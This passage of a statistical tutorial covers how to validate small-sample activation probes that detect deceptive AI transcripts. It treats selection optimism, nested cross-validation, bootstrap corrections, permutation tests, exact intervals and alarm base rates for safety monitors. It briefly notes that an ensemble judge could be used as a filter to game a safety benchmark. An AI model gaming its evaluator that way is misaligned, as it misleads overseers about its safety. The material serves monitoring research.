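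The average has no weights to overfit, so its score hardly changes between validation methods. The other two combinations score 0.02 to 0.07 higher on the predictions used to fit them than in nested cross-validation, but these higher scores are still sometimes below the performance on new data. At 200 observations, the pessimistic bias from smaller training sets outweighed the optimistic bias, which is why the researchers call the results ambiguous. The two biases will not cancel reliably, especially with 30 weights instead of six.

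With 100 or more observations, the bootstrap correction agreed with nested cross-validation to within about 0.01 for all six combinations. With 50, the corrected estimate was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the nested one for every combination except the average. For most combinations, the corrected estimate was closer to the performance on new data, because nested cross-validation shrinks the training sets twice, which lowers its estimates when there are only 50 observations. The exception was non-negative logistic regression, for which the correction gave 0.62 and nested cross-validation matched the true 0.59. The correction also takes much less computation, because it trains each base model ten times instead of 110.

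On seven real biomedical datasets, with 145 to 1,314 samples, the plain average had the best nested score or tied for it. On the breast-tumour gene-expression dataset, the best single model had an AUROC of 0.9994 on the predictions used to choose it and about 0.996 in nested cross-validation, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs was more than six times as large. Mnich and colleagues suggest that the average won because all the base models were already good and disagreed only on a handful of difficult cases, too few to learn weights from. A developer with 20 positives also has at most a handful of difficult cases, however good her probes are.

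### Folds, library size and the large-sample theory

As a rule of thumb, Phillips and colleagues set the effective sample size for a two-class problem at the number of independent observations or five times the number in the rarer class, whichever is smaller. By this rule, 1,000 independent transcripts with three positives count as 15. The developer's 60 transcripts would count as 60 if they were independent. But they come from 15 scenarios, and Phillips and colleagues count clusters instead of observations when the data are clustered, so her effective sample size is 15.

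For small effective sample sizes, they recommend more folds, up to leaving out one observation at a time when the size is very small. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez suggest 10 or 20 folds, with more for smaller samples, because each training set should resemble the full dataset. This advice doesn't suit the developer well, because an outer training set has only eight scenarios with deception, so at most eight inner folds can each contain a positive.

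Leaving out one example at a time also shifts the class balance of the training set away from the omitted example's class, the problem that Austin and colleagues described. In a stack, this could distort the combiner's weights as well as the score. A useless layer would tend to give deceptive transcripts lower out-of-fold scores than honest ones, so an unrestricted combiner would give that layer a negative weight. Retraining the probe on all the data would remove the reversed pattern but leave the negative weight in place. Using four inner folds with identical class counts avoids this, but makes the training sets smaller.

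Phillips and colleagues advise including simpler, more structured models in the library when the effective sample size is small, which favours penalised linear probes over neural networks. With 48 transcripts, the combiner cannot reliably identify poor models, and each useless candidate adds another chance that noise will produce a positive weight. Phillips and colleagues say that including a poor model does no harm because it will get a weight of zero, and Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez go further, saying that a wider grid has no downside. Both claims are nearly right when there is enough data.

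The tutorial's clinical example, which had a library of 20 candidate models, shows that the weights can vary widely between outer folds. Across the ten folds, the weight for ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.51 and ranged from 0 to 0.75, while the weight for penalised logistic regression averaged 0.11 and ranged from 0 to 0.79. The two models are close substitutes, so the stack's predictions may have varied less than its weights.

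Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez advise preferring a stack only if it clearly improves on the best single model. The stack in their simulated example, trained on 400 observations, doesn't meet that criterion. Its cross-validated squared error was 0.1584, compared with 0.1593 for the best single model, with a standard error of about 0.012 for each. On 100 test observations, the single model had the higher AUROC, 0.849 against 0.841.

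The main argument for large libraries is theoretical. *Conditional Super Learner* (2019) summarises the theory as showing that, as the sample grows, choosing among candidates by cross-validation becomes as good as knowing which is best, provided the number of candidates grows no faster than some power of the sample size. Van der Laan and colleagues built the super learner on such results, and Phillips and colleagues describe it as guaranteed to perform as well as possible, given its candidates, in large samples.

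The condition does not help decide how many candidates 48 transcripts can support, because any number of candidates is some power of 48. Thirty is 48 to the power of 0.88, and 120 is 48 to the power of 1.24. The theory describes what happens as the sample grows, and a developer with one small sample cannot tell how closely it applies to hers. It also guarantees only that the stack will do about as well as its best candidate, which could be useless. Even where the theory applies, the stack's score on the data used to fit it can be too high, because the theory covers how well the stack performs and not how accurate that score is.

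For a dataset like the developer's, a plain average over a block of layers chosen in advance is the better default. A stack with non-negative weights is a reasonable second candidate if she tests it in an outer loop, but a stack with thirty unrestricted weights is not worth trying.

### An ensemble whose rule is secret

Safety evaluators also combine classifiers. AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking nonprofit MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they respond unsafely to hazardous prompts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ensemble of language models judges the responses. Some members are safety classifiers that the team fine-tuned for this benchmark, and others are general models given suitable instructions. MLCommons considered several rules for combining their verdicts and chose one that prioritized a low rate of missed violations and repeatable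 results.

Outsiders cannot rerun the procedure for choosing this rule in an outer loop, because MLCommons keeps the exact models, the training data and the combination logic confidential. This is sensible, since a developer with the ensemble could use it as a filter and get a perfect score with a system that is less than perfectly safe. Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether they measured the ensemble's error rates on responses that played no part in choosing the rule. If they used the same responses for both, the reported rates would be somewhat optimistic, though choosing among a few rules on a large labelled set would cause far less optimism than fitting 30 weights to 48 transcripts.

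The error rates matter because Ghosh and colleagues report that the ensemble's mistakes are the largest source of error they have observed in the benchmark's scores, large enough that the plausible range for one chatbot can span several grades. An outside auditor could still test the finished ensemble without knowing how it works, by having people label fresh responses and comparing their labels with the ensemble's. MLCommons already has people check a small share of the responses. If a chatbot rarely responds unsafely, the auditor would need to have many responses labelled to find enough violations to estimate how many the ensemble misses.

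## Cheaper corrections and checks

Nested cross-validation is quick for probes. If the developer's detector were instead a fine-tuned language model that took an hour per fit, the 3,006 fits in the full nested analysis would take 125 days, while the flat search and final fit alone would take 25. Several faster methods correct the winner's score or avoid the need for a correction. A permutation test checks only whether the search found any signal at all.

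### A test set kept aside

The simplest method is to set some transcripts aside before trying anything, run the whole search on the rest, train the winning configuration and test it once on the transcripts set aside. If the developer changes the probe after seeing the score, those transcripts have become tuning data and she needs a new test set.

A quarter of her 20 positives is five, but she would have to hold out four or six because each scenario has two. With five positives and ten negatives, AUROC is based on only 50 pairs. Its standard error for a useless probe is 0.16, twice the figure for all 60 transcripts, and recall can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. The search also has 15 positives to learn from instead of 20.

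In return, a held-out set protects her against the informal choices that nested cross-validation can't rerun, because transcripts she has never looked at can't have influenced those choices. With several hundred positives, she can spare the transcripts, and a held-out set is probably the better choice. An outside tester who collects new cases provides the same protection.

Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared single hold-outs with five-fold cross-validation on 100 to 3,000 medical images. Each hold-out was one fifth of the development images and was used to score the 50 candidate settings in the hyperparameter search, so it was not a test set in the sense above. Buturović measured error as the absolute difference between the winning setting's score in the search and the retrained model's AUROC on a large separate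 test set.

With 100 images, cross-validation reduced this error by 0.109 to 0.116 compared with a fixed hold-out, in three combinations of dataset and network. With 3,000 images, the reduction was 0.011 to 0.017. A large error is expected at the smallest size because a hold-out of 20 images contains only four or five positives. In most cases, the final classifiers were about equally good under either method.

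In 11 of 12 conditions, drawing a fresh split for each candidate gave a larger error than using one fixed split. This is probably because each candidate then has its own noise, so the search has more chance variation to select from, as when Viakhirev and colleagues gave each candidate its own questions.

None of these protocols is nested. The cross-validated score is still the best of 50, and an absolute difference reflects both optimism and ordinary noise. The study is good evidence against choosing and scoring on one small split, but it doesn't show that the winner's cross-validated score is safe to report. Buturović recommends using all the scarce development data for cross-validation instead of dividing them further, but a developer who does this still has to correct the winner's score.

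### Resampling the table of predictions

Flat cross-validation can leave behind a table with one row per transcript and one column per configuration, filled with out-of-fold predictions. Tsamardinos and colleagues use this table to rerun the selection without training anything new. Their method, bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation, has four steps:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some rows come up more than once and others not at all.
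2. Choose the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that configuration on the rows that did not come up.
4. Repeat this, say 1,000 times, and report the average of the scores from step 3.

The final classifier is the one that the flat search would have produced anyway. Here is a small table, with six examples and three configurations:

| Example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
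| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Flat cross-validation selects A and reports 0.83. Three possible draws look like this:

| Rows drawn | Winner on those rows | Rows left out | Winner's score on them |
|---|---|---|---|
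| 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | A, 6 of 6 | 3, 6 | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6 | B, 6 of 6 | 4, 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 | A, 5 of 6 | 5 | 1 of 1 |

If ties go to the earlier letter, the average over all possible draws that leave out at least one row is 0.66. It would be 0.83 if the table contained only A, so the whole reduction comes from repeating the choice. B or C is chosen in 23% of the draws, usually because the rows it gets wrong were not drawn, and it is then tested on those rows. The same happens to A whenever row 6 is not drawn.

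The developer should draw whole scenarios, so that no scenario is used for both the choice and the test. Each draw would then leave out about five scenarios, with seven positives on average. For AUROC, Tsamardinos and colleagues pool predictions from different folds, which performed about as well as averaging over folds in preliminary experiments. The developer could avoid the risks of pooling by counting only positive-negative pairs from the same fold, but she would have about 28 such pairs to test on in each draw, and Tsamardinos and colleagues did not test that version.

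In their simulations, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations, flat cross-validation overstated accuracy by as much as 0.17. The nested estimate was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was more pessimistic, by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 in the worst case, which had 20 examples. But these simulations generated predictions directly instead of training models, so the smaller training sets in nested cross-validation did not lower its estimates. When Mnich and colleagues trained real stacks on 50 observations, the nested estimate was usually lower than the bootstrap-corrected one.

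Tsamardinos and colleagues also drew samples of 20 to 500 examples from nine real datasets and searched 610 configurations with ten folds. That takes 61,011 fits per sample with nesting and 6,101 without. Nested cross-validation and the bootstrap correction both had low bias, but they sometimes overestimated performance. With 40 examples, the nested AUROC was about 0.03 too high on two datasets, and the bootstrap correction was also too high on two datasets at some sizes. The classes were about equal in all nine datasets, so a sample of 60 had around 30 positives, 1.5 times as many as the developer has.

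A developer can use the saved computation to repeat the flat search with new folds. For the same number of trained models, repeated cross-validation with the bootstrap correction produced better classifiers than nested cross-validation, with similar bias in the performance estimates. The bootstrap must draw or leave out all of a transcript's predictions from different repeats together.

Dropping weak configurations after a few folds, another shortcut in the same work, is no use to her. With 100 examples or fewer, it lowered the final classifier's performance by up to 9%. The researchers suggest waiting for at least 50 out-of-fold predictions before dropping any configuration, and she has only 48 after four of her five folds.

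The bootstrap can correct only for configurations in the table. It misses informal trials whose predictions the developer didn't keep, and it can't remove a leak that affects every column, such as one from selecting features on all 60 transcripts.

### Corrections from the fold scores

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed an even simpler correction. In each fold, take the error of the configuration that won overall and subtract the lowest error that any configuration achieved in that fold. The average of these differences over the K folds estimates the optimism:

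estimated optimism = (1/K) Σₖ [eₖ(overall winner) − eₖ(winner in fold k)]

The corrected error is the selected model's cross-validated error plus the estimated optimism. In one analysis of gene-expression data, the lowest cross-validated error was 4.7% and the estimated optimism was 2.7 percentage points, so the corrected error was 7.4%. The error on separate test data was 8%.

The results were less even in simulations with 40 examples, 1,000 features and ten folds:

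| Data | Classifier | Lowest cross-validated error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shrunken centroids | 38.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Noise | Support vector machine | 47.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Noise | Nearest neighbours | 43.0% | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| Signal | Shrunken centroids | 10.6% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Signal | Nearest neighbours | 20.0% | 29.7% | 25.1% |

Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that the correction was erratic for some classifiers because each fold had only four examples. A rough calculation points to a more general cause. A single fold has 1/K of the examples, so its error is about √K times as noisy as the full cross-validated error, and chance lowers the error of its best configuration by about √K times as much. If all configurations are equally good and the true optimism is b, the method therefore estimates (√K − 1) × b. This estimate is correct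 for four folds but 2.2 times the true optimism for ten. For nearest neighbours on noise, the optimism was 7.0 points with either five or ten folds. The correction added 14.7 points with ten folds and 9.4 with five, where the calculation predicts 1.24 times the true optimism. Shrunken centroids did not follow this pattern, as their correction was only slightly too large even with ten folds.

Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, builds this scaling into the correction. For each of the K folds, Guan takes the configuration that had the lowest error in that fold and subtracts that error from the configuration's average error in the other folds. The correction is the average of these differences divided by √K. In simulations with 100 examples, 2,000 features and five folds, it raised the mean error estimate from 35.9% to 40.6%, and the true error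 was 40.8%. On noise, it raised the estimate from 44.5% to 49.1%.

Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against the Tibshirani correction. In their simulations with ten folds, it left the estimates somewhat optimistic with 20 and 40 examples and overcorrected at most larger sample sizes. With leave-one-out folds, some configuration nearly always classifies the single held-out example correctly, so the correction doubles the estimated error. An estimate of 70% becomes 140%, which is impossible.

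AUROC has a similar problem in small folds. If the developer used ten folds, each would have only 4 or 12 pairs of positive and negative examples, and at least one of 120 fairly independent probes would almost always rank every pair in a fold correctly. The corrected AUROC would then be about 2 × (cross-validated AUROC) − 1, so 0.90 would become 0.80 whether or not it was optimistic.

### The .632+ bootstrap and learning curves

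The .632+ bootstrap resamples the examples themselves and trains a new classifier on each resample. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *The .632+ Bootstrap Method*, report that it substantially outperformed ordinary cross-validation in 24 sampling experiments. A resample contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples, so the error on the left-out ones tends to be too high, while the training error is too low. The method combines the two:

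estimate = (1 − w) × training error + w × left-out error, where w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R)

R measures overfitting, from 0 when the left-out error equals the training error to 1 when the left-out error is as bad as guessing. For a useless probe with thousands of inputs and two equal classes, the training error would be about 0% and the left-out error 50%. A fixed weight of 0.632 on the left-out error would give an estimate of 31.6%, but with R = 1 the weight rises to 1 and the estimate is 50%.

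This is an alternative to cross-validation for one fixed training procedure. It doesn't remove selection optimism, so the lowest of 120 such estimates would still be too low. Including the selection would take far more work than nested cross-validation. The developer would have to run her search inside every resample, which takes 60,100 fits for 100 resamples, and keep all copies of a transcript in the same inner fold.

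In *Bias correction for selecting the minimal-error classifier from many machine learning models*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2014) fit a learning curve to each classifier. They repeatedly draw subsets of several sizes, measure the error at each size and fit an inverse power law, in which the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that this method gave better estimates in that comparison than nested cross-validation, the Tibshirani correction and a weighted-average method by Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix. The weighted-average estimates were optimistic with up to 40 examples and pessimistic with more.

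They also note that the power law may not fit and that its estimates are unstable when the original dataset is small. The developer could train on 8, 12 and 16 positives. But if she has to estimate the curve's floor, scale and exponent, it can pass through almost any three falling points, so she couldn't tell from the fit if the power law was wrong.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares the real score with scores from data in which the labels mean nothing. The developer would:

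1. Run her search and record the best AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels within each scenario, keeping the transcripts and folds as they are.
3. Rerun the entire search, over all 30 layers and four penalties, and record the best AUROC again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the labels within a scenario were unrelated to the activations. Its estimate is

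p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real run) / (B + 1)

With 200 shuffles, this takes 120,000 fits, or about 20 minutes at the assumed speed.

The developer must rerun the search each time she shuffles the labels. Suppose her best score is 0.70, the average for the best of 120 independent useless probes. If she fixed the winning layer and penalty before shuffling, she would get a p-value of about 0.005 for a probe that detects nothing. With the search rerun each time, the best scores from the shuffled runs would also average 0.70, and the p-value would be around 0.5.

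She shuffles labels within scenarios because some scenarios may provoke more deception than others. A probe that recognised those scenarios perfectly, but could not tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones within the same scenario, would have an AUROC of 0.75. It would also score 0.75 after the shuffling, so the test would not count this as detecting deception. Her ten mixed scenarios allow about 60 million arrangements of the labels. Two would allow only 36, making the smallest possible exact p-value about 0.028.

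Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used such a test when looking for a single direction in the activations of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that separates true sentences from false ones. Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within each pair of sentences 200 times and repeated the search over layers each time. On 45 pairs of common facts, the real AUROC was 0.938. The shuffled runs averaged 0.588, and 95% were below 0.664. None reached the real score, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

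The shuffled average shows that the search produces 0.088 of optimism when there is no signal. Subtracting that from 0.938 would be wrong, because optimism is usually smaller when some layers are clearly better than others. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes a similar use of shuffling on gene-expression data. After each of 20 shuffles, the researchers took the lowest error among ten classification methods to measure the bias from choosing between them.

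A small p-value shows some signal, but not how good the classifier is. Vicidomini also tested the direction on two harder sets of 250 pairs, where the AUROCs were 0.792 and 0.638. The p-value was 0.005 for all three sets, because that is the smallest value 200 shuffles can give. The test also doesn't identify what the signal is. If the deceptive transcripts were longer than the honest ones in the same scenario, a probe that measured length could pass the test.

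A large p-value is only weak evidence that there is no signal. By the same idealised calculation as before, the developer's best score would need to be about 0.77 to give p = 0.05 if her configurations were independent, or 0.71 if their scores were correlated at 0.8. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would often fail to reach significance.

### Choosing a method

The fit counts below are for the developer's 120 configurations and 60 transcripts, and exclude the 601 fits of the flat search and final probe.

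| Method | Extra cost | What it corrects | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | About five positives | Selection, including informal choices made after the set was put aside | Positives are plentiful, or an outsider can collect new ones |
| Nested cross-validation | 2,405 fits | Selection within the coded search | Fits are cheap, as with probes |
| Bootstrap bias correction | No fits, about 1,000 resamples | Selection among the configurations in the table | Fits are expensive and all predictions were saved |
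| Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction | None | Selection, often by too much | A rough check with four or five large folds |
| Guan's correction | None | Selection, scaled for the number of folds | Only the errors in each fold are available |
| .632+ bootstrap | 60,100 fits with the search included | Training-set bias, and selection only if the search is rerun | One configuration was fixed in advance |
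| Inverse power law | Repeated fits at several sample sizes | Selection, if the curve fits | There are enough data to check the curve |
| Permutation test | 120,000 fits for 200 shuffles | Nothing, but it accounts for selection when testing for signal | Before collecting more labels or claiming that a probe works at all |

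## How much uncertainty remains, and what an alarm threshold needs

Suppose the developer runs nested cross-validation, keeps each scenario within a single fold, and gets an average AUROC of 0.75 on the outer folds. That estimate is free of selection optimism but still imprecise. Even for one fixed probe tested on 20 independent positives and 40 independent negatives, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89. The probe could plausibly be anything from not much better than guessing to quite good.

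### How far estimates fall from the truth

*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* (Dougherty and Dalton, 2013) describes an experiment with gene-expression data from 295 breast-cancer patients. The researchers drew 50 patients at random, trained a linear classifier on ten selected genes and estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation. They took its error on the other 245 patients as the true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates varied widely and were almost unrelated to the true errors, so a low estimate gave hardly any reason to expect a better classifier.

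Cross-validation estimates the average performance of a training procedure better than it estimates the error of one classifier. For someone who wants that average, Dougherty and Dalton go too far in calling such estimates worthless, but the scatter is still a problem.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found that cross-validated accuracy in brain imaging was typically wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A simulation with 100 examples and a classifier of known accuracy gave errors of similar size. Even with 100 independent test examples, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 75% of the time would fall within about 7 points of the truth in only 90% of tests. Errors are larger on real data because samples from the same person or session are correlated. The median sample size in the 642 imaging studies that Varoquaux counted was 89.

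Varoquaux also shows that more of this noise lets a search over many analyses find higher scores by chance. He scrambled the labels of one person's brain scans so that the true accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard analyses. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 recording sessions, but went as high as 71% with only four.

### Why the folds give no reliable standard error

The scores from five-fold cross-validation depend on each other, because the training sets overlap and every transcript is used for both training and testing. If one transcript has the wrong label, it probably counts as an error when the developer tests on it, and it also distorts the four probes trained on it. A developer who divides the standard deviation of the five scores by √5 to get a standard error is wrongly treating them as independent.

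Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analyse what this does to the variance. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is

variance = σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single example. ω is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, which arises because the same classifier made both. γ is the covariance between errors in different folds, which arises because the training sets overlap and each example is used for both training and testing. The usual standard error includes only σ²/n.

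Small correlations between errors matter because there are many pairs of errors. If each pair among the developer's 60 transcripts had a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the mean error would be 1 + 59 × 0.02 = 2.18 times as large as the usual formula gives. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations of linear regression, covariance between folds made up a large part of the variance in small samples. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per fitted parameter.

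Their theorem says that no formula applied to the errors from one round of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. They first show that such a formula could only use products of pairs of errors. Its expected value would then be

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

where μ is the mean error and a, b and c are weights. To match the true variance, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But to remove μ², they must add up to 0, so no choice of weights works. Put less formally, one round of cross-validation produces one average, and a single average can't show how much such averages vary from dataset to dataset.

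Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve this, because the new errors come from the same 60 transcripts. If the developer ran 20 repeats and divided the standard deviation of her 100 fold scores by √100, the resulting standard error would be misleadingly small.

A correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, include in a comparison of 13 interval methods, shows how little repeats can add. It applies to repeated random splits into training and test data, and replaces the usual formula with

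standard error² = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

where J is the number of splits and s² is the variance of their scores. With 48 transcripts for training and 12 for testing, the second term is 0.25, however many splits the developer runs. For 100 splits, the corrected standard error is about five times the uncorrected one. It can never fall below half the standard deviation between splits. The correction is a rule of thumb, but it is cheap and easy to apply.

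### An interval from cross-validation inside cross-validation

The uncorrected intervals can be much too narrow when the data have far more features than observations, as a probe's data often do. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which were informative, and fitted a penalised logistic regression with a fixed penalty. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. The usual variance estimate was about 2.65 times too small, which an average correlation of about 0.02 between errors is enough to explain.

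Their remedy is to observe how far cross-validation misses on data it has not used:

1. Divide the data at random into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get an estimated error.
3. Train a classifier on all K − 1 folds and test it on the fold set aside to get a held-out error.
4. Record the squared difference between the estimated error and the held-out error.
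5. Estimate the noise in the held-out error, which is the variance of the individual errors in that fold divided by their number.
6. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data. Subtract the average noise from the average squared difference.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. The subtraction is necessary because the squared difference in step 4 also includes chance variation in the small held-out fold:

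E[(estimate − true error)²] = E[(estimate − held-out error)²] − E[(held-out error − true error)²]

Suppose the developer's inner cross-validation gives an error of 25%, and the probe then misclassifies 5 of the 12 held-out transcripts, or 41.7%. Subtracting the estimated noise of 0.0221 from the squared difference of 0.0278 leaves 0.0057. The result for a single fold can easily be negative, so Bates and colleagues average over 200 random divisions in their experiments.

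They then multiply the result by (K − 1)/K, because it describes cross-validation on less than the full dataset. The square root is the standard error, which they restrict to between one and √K times the usual standard error. They also correct the centre of the interval for the smaller training sets. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the centre.

In a second run of the simulation, the usual intervals missed the fitted model's error 28% of the time, while the new ones, which were about 1.5 times as wide, missed it 13% of the time. With the new method, an estimated error of 41%, which is typical for this simulation, would have a 90% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The estimate is almost unbiased, but the interval includes error rates for both a useful classifier and one that does no better than guessing.

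Bates and colleagues call this method nested cross-validation, which is also the name of the procedure for testing a search over configurations. Both have an inner and an outer loop, but here the inner loop estimates an error to compare with the held-out error. It does not choose a configuration, and Bates and colleagues say they do not pursue that problem. A reader who finds "nested cross-validation" in a paper should check which procedure was used, because an interval around the best of 120 flat scores is still centred on an optimistic estimate.

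The developer can combine the two by treating the whole search as part of training. In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, the interval takes 3,000 fits with five folds and 200 repeats. Replacing each fit with a search over 120 configurations, with one inner fold for each fold still in the training set, would bring the total to about 1.2 million fits, which would take a little over three hours at the assumed 0.01 seconds per fit.

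Later tests of the intervals disagree somewhat. In *Is K-Fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* (2024), Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues found that the intervals contained the true value more often than the usual ones did. But the intervals also varied a good deal from sample to sample and were wider than necessary in small samples. Gorriz and colleagues were comparing them with their own method, on problems with few features.

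Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, who had no method to promote, found remarkably accurate coverage at 100 and 500 examples, with intervals only slightly too wide. Their result is an average over many datasets, so the intervals could still vary a lot within any one of them. Their main analysis also excluded three data sources on which every method did badly. We can't infer much from either result about 60 transcripts with only 20 positives.

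If the classifier tends to get transcripts from the same scenario right or wrong together, step 5 underestimates the noise in the held-out fold. The developer then subtracts too little, and her interval tends to be too wide. The method also needs a separate error for each example, so it works for error rates but not directly for AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of examples. For AUROC, Bates and colleagues cite a standard error by LeDell and colleagues that becomes accurate as the sample grows.

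### Exact intervals for a finished probe

The calculation is much simpler if the developer tests one finished probe, with a fixed threshold, on independent examples that weren't used to build it. Each positive then has the same chance of being caught, so the number caught follows a binomial distribution.

Suppose the probe catches 18 of 20 unsafe cases, a measured recall of 90%. The exact 95% interval, which contains every recall reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 68% to 99%. If the true recall were 68%, the probe would catch 18 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99%, the probe would catch 18 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The probe might therefore miss as many as one unsafe case in three or as few as one in a hundred.

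| Positives caught | Measured recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

For false alarms, the developer mainly wants to know how high the rate could be, so a one-sided limit is enough. If the probe flags none of 40 negatives, the 95% upper limit is the rate f at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

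(1 − f)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so f = 7.2%

A probe that wrongly flags 7% of ordinary transcripts would be unusable in most settings, yet it would produce no false positives in about 1 in 20 tests of this size.

The same equation gives the number of negatives she needs. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, she needs 299 negatives with no false alarms. For a rate below 0.1%, she needs 2,995. The upper limit after n negatives with no false alarms is about 3/n. If there is one false alarm, she needs 473 negatives to support the 1% claim. She should fix the sample size beforehand, because adding negatives until the result looks good gives the probe several chances to pass.

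### When 20 positives count as 13

Cross-validated predictions only roughly meet the assumptions behind these intervals. The developer's out-of-fold predictions come from five probes with correlated errors, not from the probe she will use. If she chose the threshold on the same scores, the counts are also optimistic. The exact interval is therefore best read as the least uncertainty she could reasonably claim.

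Her transcripts also come in groups. If there are m transcripts from each scenario and the outcomes within a scenario have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This gives the earlier figure of 13 for 20 positives in pairs with a correlation of 0.5. Catching 90% of 13 would give an interval of roughly 61% to 99%, instead of 68% to 99% for 20. At the same correlation, the 40 negatives count as only about 20, a larger reduction, because five scenarios contain four each. If the test produces no false positives, the upper limit on the false-positive rate then rises from 7.2% to about 14%.

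She doesn't know that the correlation is 0.5, and ten pairs are too few to estimate it well. She could assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, and count each scenario once, which leaves her with ten positives.

She would gain little from generating more transcripts in the same scenarios, because the effective size in the formula approaches the number of scenarios divided by ρ as m grows. Ten scenarios with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to at most 20 independent positives, even with a thousand deceptive transcripts from each.

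### From error rates to alarms

Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts and one in 10,000 is unsafe. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. In general,

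share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The next table keeps recall at 90% and the base rate at one in 10,000:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million transcripts | Share of alarms that are real | Clean negatives needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 2,995 |
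| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 29,956 |

Finding no false positives among forty negatives gives almost no information about where a probe falls in this table. If its true false-positive rate were at the 7.2% limit, the probe would raise about 72,000 false alarms per million transcripts, and only one alarm in 800 would be real.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The probe reduces a million transcripts to 10,000 and keeps most of the unsafe ones, which helps if a second, more expensive check can process that many. But 112 transcripts for each real case may be too many if people have to read every alarm.

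The base rate is also uncertain, especially when the developer has seen only a few real cases. With the same probe, 48% of alarms would be real if one transcript in 100 were unsafe, but only 0.09% would be real if it were one in 100,000. The developer can't estimate the base rate from the labelled set, because its share of deceptive transcripts, one third, is a result of how she collected them. At that base rate, about 98% of alarms would be real.

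### Many negatives, few positives

Ordinary transcripts are usually plentiful, so the developer can often estimate the false-positive rate precisely. She could set the threshold on one large batch and test it on another. If the probe flagged 1,000 of 100,000 independent safe transcripts in the second batch, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 0.94% to 1.06%.

She would have to assume that nearly all of these transcripts are safe, and errors in that assumption matter more at strict thresholds. At a base rate of one in 10,000, about ten of the 100,000 are unsafe. Ten extra flags hardly change a count of 1,000 false alarms. But if the true false-positive rate were 0.01%, there would be only about ten false alarms, and counting the unsafe transcripts among them could double the measured rate. At that threshold, someone has to read every flagged transcript before counting it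 as a false alarm. The batch should also come from the setting where the monitor will run, and many transcripts from one user or one automated task provide less information than the same number of independent transcripts.

None of these transcripts improves the estimate of recall, because recall depends only on positives. Even with 100,000 negatives, the interval for a recall of 18 out of 20 is still 68% to 99%. In the example with 100 unsafe transcripts per million, the developer could predict the number of false alarms to within a few percent, but the expected number of missed cases could be anywhere from 1 to 32.

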